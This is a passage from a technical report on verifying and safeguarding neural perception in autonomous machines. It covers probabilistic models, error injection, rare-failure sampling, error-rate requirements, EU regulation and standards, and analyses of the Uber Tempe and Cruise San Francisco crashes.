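Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects doubtful outputs during operation. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to look for patterns in the network's internal values that occurred with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image produces one of these patterns, the guard discards it and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

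The guard passed 82.1 per cent of the images. On those, accuracy rose to about 66 per cent for position and 76 per cent for heading, and the researchers calculated lower probabilities of passing either limit. The two-step calculation gives the same picture:

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong right turn at the first step | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Second right turn after that | 3.7% | 1.8% |
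| Heading limit passed by the second step | 0.98% | 0.43% |

The risk falls by more than half, although accuracy rises by only a few percentage points. Most of the gain comes from reducing one kind of error, in which TaxiNet reports a right-pointing aircraft as pointing left, which makes the controller turn the wrong way again. The guard cuts the rate of this error from 10.7 to 4.8 per cent of right-pointing aircraft.

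The model's assumptions favour the guard, however. The aircraft stays still while the camera takes another image, and every new image has the same 82.1 per cent chance of passing. At that rate, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If low sun caused the rejection, the next image would probably fail too. A real aircraft would also keep rolling between images.

### Longer runs and changing light

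The TaxiNet model assumes that the mix of images stays fixed and that the test images represent it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones to examine what happens when the light changes. TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones.

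They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and ran it for 20 steps at a time. The table gives the highest probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of passing a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
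| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | Pooled images | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single confusion matrix for all the images, as if the light changed at random from step to step. Its result is close to 29 per cent, the average of the all-bright and all-dark rows. An airport with equal amounts of bright and dark conditions would therefore get a reasonable estimate of its total number of failures. But the pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. Pooling also makes it easy to miss an obvious remedy, which is to use the system only in good light.

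Watson and colleagues found a similar difference for a simulated model racing car that steers by lidar. On a circuit of four left turns, the car had up to a 33.8 per cent chance of hitting the edge or running out of time. With four right turns, this fell to 6.9 per cent, and on straight track the car never failed. A designer could allow the car on clockwise circuits while improving its left turns.

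The method also covers long journeys. Suppose the aircraft starts in a position from which it has at most a 1 per cent chance of failing in the next 20 bright steps. The researchers showed that if it survives those steps, its new position meets the same condition. Its chance of failing over k such periods is therefore at most 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or 9.6 per cent for ten periods. The researchers warn that their models are simplified and that the high probabilities should not be taken literally.

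### Uncertain entries in the matrix

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the aircraft's probability of failure. However, their software could analyze at most four steps within a two-hour limit.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put a range of probabilities into the model instead of a single figure. They studied a simulated car that uses the neural network YOLO11 to detect a stationary obstacle and has to brake for it. They drove the car towards the obstacle 500 times at a constant speed and collected 181,000 outputs from the network. They grouped these into distance bands and calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each band. They then widened each interval because the detection rate can vary within a band.

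Narrow bands contain few images, so their confidence intervals are wide. Widening the bands puts more images in each but hides larger changes within it, so the engineer has to add a bigger margin.

To check the models, the researchers let the car brake by itself in another 500 runs. It started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and they counted anything closer than 5 metres as a crash. The car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash rate between 62 and 70 per cent. The task left little room for error, since to avoid a crash the car had to decelerate at 4.4 m/s² if it braked immediately and at 8 m/s² if it started a second later.

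Models with a single detection rate per band, as in an ordinary confusion matrix, never gave a range that included the true result, whatever the width of the bands. The models with widened intervals always did, but their answers were less precise, especially with broad bands, where the range can be too wide to help with a decision.

### Injecting errors into a simulation

Engineers have to simplify the machine's movements to keep the number of states in a Markov chain manageable. A simulator can calculate those movements in more detail. It also tracks the true position of every object, and in a method called error injection, engineers corrupt that information before passing it to the control software. This method doesn't require realistic camera images, and engineers can choose exactly which error occurs and when.

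Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, used it on a self-driving car that has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five other vehicles with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h, and the car has to find a gap between them. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without errors and 9,661 with one of six kinds:

| Injected error | What the control software receives |
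|---|---|
| Missed detection | One of the vehicles is absent |
| Blind region | All vehicles within an angle of 40 to 60 degrees are absent |
| Phantom | A vehicle that does not exist |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees |
| Linear drift | All distances to the intersection are wrong by the same percentage |
| Latency | Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late |

All of them except linear drift significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car closer to other vehicles, but the increase in collisions was not statistically significant.

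Nascimento and colleagues also varied how long errors lasted. A "permanent" error stayed for the whole run. An "intermittent" error was redrawn at random in every 14.5-millisecond cycle, so it almost never lasted as long as a second. Neither setting reproduces well the many real errors that fall between these extremes, such as a vehicle disappearing behind a lamp post for a second and then returning.

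### Searching for rare failures

Random injection works if failures are fairly common, but if they are rare, engineers can run thousands of simulations without seeing one. If 10,000 runs produce no crash, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a crash per run is below about 3 in 10,000.

Importance sampling gets around this by making errors more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a crash requires three misses in a row, and the detector misses 1 frame in 100 independently. The true probability is one in a million. If the engineer makes the simulated detector miss half of all frames, one run in eight crashes. Three misses in a row are now 125,000 times as common as in reality, so the engineer counts each crash as only 1/125,000 of a crash:

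1/8 × 1/125,000 = 1/1,000,000

The result is correct, and a few dozen runs are enough to get close to it.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, used a more elaborate version for a car following 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h. The front car brakes abruptly, and the following car brakes once its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. The researchers counted a gap of less than 2 metres as a crash.

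They wanted the simulated detector to make the same errors as a real one, so they ran a detector on real traffic images from the KITTI collection and trained a small neural network to predict when the detector would miss a vehicle. This perception error model uses the vehicle's type and position, the direction it faces and how much of it is hidden. The model replaces the camera and the detector in the simulator.

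The remaining problem is choosing which errors to make more common. The researchers ran 100 simulations, picked out those that came closest to a crash, and made the errors in those runs more likely in the next 100. They repeated this ten times. By the end, the simulated detector worked almost normally at safe distances and failed often only where a miss would prevent the car from stopping in time.

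| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector always misses half the frames | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector always misses half the frames | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling, after ten rounds of 100 runs | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The crude method produced the highest share of crashes but by far the worst estimate. It makes the detector fail even at moments when a miss doesn't matter, so each crash it produces includes many unnecessary errors and is extremely unlikely. Counting crashes in such a test doesn't show how often they would happen on the road.

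Nobody can check the figure of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ by ordinary simulation, which would take hundreds of trillions of runs to produce a single crash. The standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ covers only the randomness of the sampling. The crash probability is so small mainly because the error model uses a new random draw in each frame to determine whether the detector misses the car. If the real detector missed one car in a million in every frame that car appeared in, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶.

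### A commercial truck planner

Researchers had mostly tried such searches on simple driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and random noise distorts the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 metres, the typical error along the road is 2 metres.

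The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary runs, which took 26 hours. A simple driving model that researchers often use for comparison crashed in 40 per cent of its runs. A search tested only on the simple model could therefore have found failures without being of much use for commercial software.

The researchers then tried two ways of searching for noise that causes collisions. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program earns rewards for causing a collision using noise that is as likely as possible. After 1,000 training runs, it caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 test runs, but the collisions were very similar and often depended on improbable noise. The other method trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and far more likely to occur under the assumed noise.

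In four of the nine collisions, avoiding the other vehicle would at some point have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck could not do. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner. They also ran the stress-testing program with the other vehicle cutting in 5 metres nearer or farther away, and all 200 runs ended in a collision, so the weakness was not confined to one exact starting position.

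### Where the test differs from the real machine

A closed-loop test can model the feedback correctly and still give a wrong answer because the errors it uses don't represent those the machine would make in use. All 181,000 outputs that Cleaveland and colleagues collected came from computer-generated images of the same obstacle, a red Toyota Prius. They may describe very well how the network detects that car in that simulator, but they don't show whether it would detect a white lorry against a bright sky. Confidence intervals don't help with this, since more pictures of the Prius would narrow them without adding any pictures of lorries.

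Innes and Ramamoorthy avoided artificial images by learning from real ones, but their error model leaves out the weather, the time of day and reflections from the road. It also can't produce false positives, so tests that use it would never catch the car braking for an object that isn't there and being hit from behind. The researchers acknowledge both limits and expect a company to record many more conditions for each image.

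Warner and colleagues instead treat their noise as the worst that the truck's specification allows. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This argument is sensible if real errors also vary randomly around zero. But a badly calibrated sensor might place every vehicle 2 metres too far away for an entire journey. Each error would be within the normal range, yet the simulation would almost never produce such a long series of errors in the same direction. The study does not examine how well its simulator results apply on the road.

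The simulation can also model the machine incorrectly. For example, a forklift simulator that left out the load would not show the danger of braking hard while carrying one. People's reactions affect the result as well. If a simulated pedestrian always stands still, the test misses cases where a real person would step out of the forklift's path or back into it.

Engineers can check some of this before relying on the result by comparing how long misses last in real recordings and in the simulation. If the forklift's classifier sometimes misses a person for two seconds in recordings, but the simulated one never misses a person for more than three frames, the calculated probability is unreliable however many runs it is based on. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes such a check in its method, which first calculates a safety guarantee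 from sample runs and then tests whether it holds in the setting where the machine will work.

A failure that a search has found is easier to check than a probability. Engineers can look for the same sequence of errors in recordings and repeat it on a test track with a soft dummy. If the truck hits the dummy, the danger is real, even if its probability in the simulation was only 10⁻¹⁵. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations and kinds of error that the engineers gave it.

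## Setting the error rate and safeguards that the machine needs

Once engineers know which errors can hurt someone, they have to tell the developers how often the classifier may make those errors. A worked example by Hawkins, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), shows this step for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs on UK roads.

### From missed signs to missed frames

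Engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of stop signs it will encounter over that distance, which gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so they also specify how many frames must show a detection before the car can respond safely. Finally, they use the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road to work out how early the detections must come.

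Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The detector finds stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it does not report one, with a figure of 99 per cent per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement limits false detections because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Its wording could either allow false detections in up to 1 per cent of frames or forbid only those that the detector reports with more than 99 per cent confidence. On the first reading, at ten frames a second, the detector could report 360 non-existent signs an hour, so the car would have to wait for several detections before braking. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign could still cause enough false detections to make the car brake. The third requirement matters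 at complicated junctions, where a car may brake abruptly for a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway.

The example illustrates a procedure and leaves out most of the numbers behind it. The right-hand column below fills the gaps with invented ones.

| Step | Hawkins | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable missed signs | No figure | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| Stop signs on the route | No figure | 500 per 1,000 miles |
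| Tolerable probability of missing a sign | No figure | 1 in 50,000 |
| Detections needed per sign | No figure | 5 frames |
| Speed and braking | No figure | 50 km/h, 3 m/s² |
| Range | 80 metres | 80 metres |
| Detection rate | 95% of frames | To be determined |

At 50 km/h the car needs 32 metres to stop. That leaves 48 metres for detection, or 34 frames at ten frames a second. If the detector misses 5 per cent of frames independently, the probability of fewer than five detections is below 10⁻³⁴, so requiring a 95 per cent detection rate per frame is far stricter than necessary.

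But if the detector averages 95 per cent because it misses one sign in twenty in every frame, the car drives past 25 stop signs per 1,000 miles, which is 2,500 times the limit. A per-frame detection rate alone therefore can't guarantee the result the engineers started from. They need a requirement for each sign, such as "at least five detections before the car is 32 metres away, for all but one sign in 50,000". To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets it, they would need about 150,000 approaches without a failure, which would take about 300,000 miles of driving.

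The range also depends on the missing figures. At 80 km/h, the same braking takes 82 metres, so detecting the object at 80 metres would be too late.

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one target for the developers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The engineers have to justify that a detector with this score meets all three, which is difficult because good precision can make up for poor recall in the score. The detector also has to reach 0.90 in different levels of rain, fog, glare, light, damage to the sign and obstruction. These levels allow 1,728 combinations, and the developers are supposed to have images of every combination that can occur. Their collection has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or about 1,200 per kind on average. They therefore add artificial rain, fog and glare to existing images, but a detector that copes with artificial fog may not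 cope with real fog.

### When the classifier cannot meet the target

In the event tree for the forklift, a site that accepts 0.0005 injuries per truck a year could allow one persistent miss in 5,000 encounters, if the driver fails to act half the time. Suppose tests show only that the classifier misses no more than one person in 500. The estimate is then ten times too high:

20 × 1/500 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 injuries a year

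The developers could try to cut the classifier's miss rate tenfold. They could instead add a fence that reduces encounters from 20 to 2 a year, or a second device that stops the truck in nine out of ten cases that the classifier misses. Either safeguard would bring the estimate down to the limit. It would also make testing easier, because showing a miss rate of one in 500 takes about 1,500 encounters without a miss, while showing one in 5,000 takes about 15,000.

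The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to first remove the hazard or reduce the risk through design, then add protective devices, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. Guards and protective devices must not create additional hazards, so each time engineers add a safeguard, they have to check again how a misclassification could lead to harm.

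| Safeguard | Link that it breaks | New harm that it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | A miss has to last longer to cause a collision, and the impact is weaker | Trips take longer, so the truck spends more time near people |
| Restricted operating area | People and the truck no longer meet | A fence can trap someone or push pedestrians onto another busy route |
| Second sensor of a different kind | The machine can detect a person whom the classifier misses | More false stops |
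| Conventional device that overrides the AI | A wrong label no longer decides whether the truck brakes | The truck stops for harmless objects, so staff switch the device off |
| Run-time guard | A doubtful output does not reach the controls | The truck keeps moving while it waits for a better image |
| Defined safe state | The machine ends the dangerous movement when it detects a problem | The stop itself drops a load or leaves a car standing in traffic |

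**Lower speed.** If someone steps out 8 metres ahead of a truck travelling at 12 km/h, the truck needs 2.5 metres to brake, so the classifier has about 1.65 seconds to detect them. At 6 km/h the braking distance falls to about 0.6 metres, and the classifier has 4.4 seconds. But if the site buys a second truck to make up for the slower trips, the number of encounters may double.

**Restricted area.** A physical gate enforces the restriction however badly the classifier performs. A rule such as "only in daylight" is weaker because a person or system has to notice when it gets dark. The hands-free motorway feature failed in this way when its software misidentified the road the car was on.

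The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the truck combines the two. If the truck brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses only people whom both sensors miss, but it also stops for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both report a person, it makes few false stops, but a miss by either sensor is enough to cause a collision.

**Conventional override.** A laser scanner can cut the forklift's drive whenever anything enters a fixed zone ahead. It doesn't label objects, so it can't misclassify a person as a box. The zone has to be at least as long as the braking distance, which is up to 3 metres at 12 km/h, or 5 metres with a load that requires gentle braking. But the forklift has to get much closer than that to the pallets it lifts. If the designer switches the scanner off near the racks, the people working there lose its protection. It is better to shorten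 the zone as the forklift slows down, since the braking distance at a quarter of the speed is only a sixteenth as long.

In Hawkins's example, the software can use a run-time guard to reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera. The guard on the taxiing aircraft more than halved one calculated risk, but only in a model where the aircraft stood still between images. The forklift travels a third of a metre for every image the guard rejects. A guard also does little when the classifier confidently fails to recognise a crouching worker in a sharp, well-lit image.

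A forklift can usually reach a safe state by stopping, but an aircraft in flight can't, and an underwater vehicle that surfaces may come up beneath a ship. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and nothing the machine holds may fall. The safe state for a loaded forklift may therefore be a gentle stop. If the classifier wrongly reports a clear floor and nothing contradicts it, nothing will trigger the safe state.

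Two safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold don't necessarily cut it a hundredfold together. If the fence prevents most encounters except those at the racks, where the scanner is off, adding the scanner may reduce the risk very little.

### Moving the threshold

A classifier usually gives each detection a score between 0 and 1, and the truck brakes if the score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, engineers have to weight missed people and false stops by the harm each causes.

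Suppose 1,000 trucks have 20,000 encounters with people in a year. One in 8 persistent misses injures someone, as in the event tree with the inattentive driver. One in 10,000 false stops injures someone because the load falls or the truck tips.

| Threshold | People missed | Injuries from misses | False stops | Injuries from false stops | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
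| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 30,000 | 3.0 | 3.25 |

The middle threshold is the safest, although the lowest one misses the fewest people. A miss is 1,250 times as likely to injure someone as a false stop (1/8 divided by 1/10,000), so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 1,250 false stops for each miss it prevents:

- From 0.8 to 0.5, it adds 4,000 false stops and prevents 16 misses, or 250 for each miss.
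- From 0.5 to 0.2, it adds 25,000 false stops and prevents 2 misses, or 12,500 for each miss.

If the trucks ran empty and only one false stop in 200,000 injured someone, the lowest threshold would be the safest, with 0.4 injuries a year compared with about 0.53 for the middle one. So the best threshold depends on the load as well as the classifier.

The table counts every injury equally. If the average injury from a collision were 20 times as serious as one from a false stop, the lowest threshold would again be best. But false stops also tempt people to switch the braking off. In the earlier example, a truck without automatic braking injured 0.5 people a year, so if annoyed supervisors disabled the braking on one of the 1,000 trucks, that truck would add as many injuries as all the failures to detect people at the middle threshold.

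Hawkins's developers train many models and choose one that no other candidate beats on both kinds of error. Several models can meet this condition with very different balances between the two errors, so the developers then have to consider what the car does after each kind. The target of 0.90 for mean average precision isn't enough to decide this, because that measure summarises performance over many thresholds and does not determine which threshold the car should use.

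### When the law treats a classifier as a safety component

Legal duties also depend on the consequences of an error. The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems. An AI system built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body must check that the product meets the legal requirements (a third-party conformity assessment).

The European Union amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026 to explain what counts as a safety function. A component qualifies in either of two ways:

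- It fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property.

The amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, automation or quality control, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules by describing a dangerous function as a convenience.

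The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two tests with examples. They count false negatives, false positives and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions as possible failures.

| AI system | Main purpose | Possible result of an error | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot when a person enters its cell | Preventing injury | The robot hits someone | Yes, by purpose |
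| Control of lift doors | Efficient operation | The doors injure someone | Yes, by consequence |
| Targeting for a crop sprayer | Saving chemicals | It sprays a person nearby | Yes, by consequence |
| Control of combustion in a gas appliance | Saving energy | Carbon monoxide or fire | Yes, if the design allows this |
| Thermostat that learns a household's routine | Comfort | A cold room or a higher bill | No |

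On the forklift, the classifier that triggers braking for people passes the first test. A classifier that only finds boxes to lift fails the first test because it has a different purpose, but it passes the second if mistaking a person for a box could make the truck drive into that person. The classifier that counts pallets for the stock records passes neither test.

For the second test, the Commission lists the system's architecture and its failure modes and effects as the main evidence. Most of this evidence comes from analysis that safety engineers already do. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, but the draft gives no probability above which an error counts.

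The gas appliance example suggests that safeguards can change how a component is classified. If a conventional scanner reliably stopped the forklift regardless of the box-finding classifier's output, the classifier's errors might no longer endanger anyone. The braking classifier would keep its classification because of its purpose.

These guidelines are a draft from May 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. They predate the July amendment and quote the old definition. The European Commission's accompanying *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

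The Act's main requirements for high-risk AI in products take effect on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Article 111, which contains this exemption, does not mention retraining, so a company that regularly retrains its mammography software will have to judge whether a new version significantly changes the design.

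### Machines that keep learning

The requirements for AI in machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act's test still determines which systems are high-risk. The two laws define a safety component differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, the component can be software, but a supplier must sell it independently and the machine must be able to function without it. A braking classifier could qualify if sold as an add-on, but not if the truck's manufacturer built it in.

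This difference matters less for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The regulation places both separately sold components and built-in systems in Part A of its list of products that need special assessment procedures. The Commission's draft guidelines treat safety components on that list as high-risk under the AI Act.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A truck that adjusts its classifier during operation seems to fit the term. It is less clear whether the term covers a classifier that was trained at the factory and no longer changes. If it doesn't, a person detector sold separately as a protective device would still fall under Part B of the list, where manufacturers may be able to assess it themselves if they follow recognised standards.

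From 20 January 2027, manufacturers of self-evolving machines must include hazards from the machine's foreseeable evolution in their risk assessment. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and the machine must be correctable at all times. Software-based safety systems must allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must remain available for a year. These records could help investigators find out whether the classifier missed a person or the brakes failed.

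The regulation also requires that errors in the logic of any control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations". If every miss counts as such an error, a classifier with a known miss rate can't literally meet this requirement. But where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires manufacturers to come as close to it as possible. For the forklift, this favours a scanner or a lower speed over a claim that the classifier will rarely be wrong.

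### Where the technical standards stand

Engineers have little settled guidance on turning these duties into a design. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which ISO/IEC (2024) published as a technical report, covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a classifier that triggers the brakes.
- Conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI, such as the laser scanner.
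- AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

The report describes properties, risks and methods, including supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. It focuses on protective functions and offers no method for using AI in inherently safe design or in information for users. It notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI, and warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

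A three-part series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses, and engineers will apply them alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance, and part 3 will provide examples. ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was a committee draft by 2026, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April. A committee draft can still change considerably, so manufacturers can't yet treat the series as a settled basis for a design.

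ISO/PAS 8800, which includes a causal model of AI errors, remains the published specification for road vehicles. ISO (2024) has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026, but lists two preliminary projects for that revision, 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned. Car makers therefore still have to work with the first edition and set their own error rates.

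## Checking the analysis against accidents and near misses

Once a machine is in use, its accidents and near misses show whether engineers chose the right error rates and safeguards. But an error that came before an accident may not have caused it. To find out whether it did, investigators use counterfactual analysis. They rebuild the timeline from recorded data and work out what would have happened if the label had been correct. They then work out what would have happened if each other safeguard, such as the driver or an emergency brake, had worked.

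Suppose a forklift travelling at 12 km/h hits a person its classifier missed, and the truck needs 2.5 metres to brake. If the person stepped out 8 metres ahead, a correct label would have prevented the collision. If they stepped out 2 metres ahead, the truck would have hit them even with a correct label, but at about 5 km/h instead of 12. In that case the miss did not cause the collision, although it probably made the injury worse.

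More than one failure in the same accident can pass this test. If either a correct label or an attentive driver would have saved the person, the accident required both the misclassification and the driver's inattention, like two events under an AND gate in a fault tree.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's own data:

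| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
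| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 63 km/h. Its sensors had detected her from 107 metres away, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

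Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been. Without past movement to predict her path from, it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, so it never predicted that she would walk across.

The pedestrian would probably have survived if the software had labelled her correctly and kept that label. The software did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from a person's movements if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. A single correct label 2.6 seconds before impact would have helped little, because the software would again have discarded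 its record of her movements when the label changed.

The forklift's classifier is most dangerous when it repeats the same error, but in the Tempe crash much of the failure came from the software changing its label for the pedestrian. A confusion matrix would show how often the software labeled a pedestrian as a vehicle or a bicycle, but not how often it switched between those labels.

The software also delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking or a very abrupt increase in braking. It used that second to check the danger and give the operator time to take over, but it did not warn the operator. Uber had introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the software then found that its permitted braking could not prevent the crash, it did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

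Removing the delay alone would still have left an impact speed of roughly 56 km/h, based on the recorded speeds. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking at 7 m/s² immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. The brakes could reach about 9 m/s², which would have just stopped the car before it hit her if they had responded instantly.

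Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking for pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, also tested the same model of car on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

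The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could have prevented the crash. This estimate is cautious because it seems to require the driver to brake 2.1 seconds before impact, the time a full stop takes. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time, so braking about 1.1 seconds before impact would have been enough.

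The accident therefore depended on several failures, including the misclassification. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate supervision of operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also trained operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for this.

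After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for such crossings, and to brake without the delay. In a simulation of the accident, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had made all of these changes at once, and the new software also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show which change would have saved her. To find out, engineers would have to rerun the simulation with one change at a time, for example with the same wrong labels but an unbroken record of her movements.

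### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise (2024) published a technical investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. The investigation relied on Cruise's data, and the published version blacks out much of the description of how the software works.

A Nissan with a human driver hit the woman first, at 35 km/h, as she crossed against a pedestrian signal. The impact carried her onto the Nissan and then threw her into the next lane, where the Cruise car was travelling at about 30 km/h. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

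The Cruise car correctly identified and tracked the pedestrian until the first collision. After that, its classification of her became intermittent, and it started to brake only 0.25 seconds before hitting her. To avoid hitting her, it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. Even if it had classified her correctly at that moment, it would have had to request braking immediately, although braking earlier than it did could have reduced the impact speed.

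A car that predicted where she might land could have done better. Exponent says the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, which put 2.1 seconds between the Nissan hitting her and the car's last chance to brake. Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her, partly because people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But a computer may be able to react faster, so this does not show what the car could have done.

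The dragging had a different cause. After the impact, the Cruise car braked to a stop, stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove another 6 metres with the woman underneath it, reaching 12 km/h. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane. If the software had identified a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

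To prevent this, the software needed the pedestrian's correct position. Labelling her correctly would not have prevented it, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only her raised leg, and the software had lost track of where she was.

An error in the car's map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but the map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept this as a place to stop. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated this as a fault, without ever recognising that someone was underneath.

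These counterfactuals explain the car's movement better than they explain the woman's injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that pulling over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The technical analysis does not separate the injuries caused by the Nissan, the first impact with the Cruise car and the dragging.

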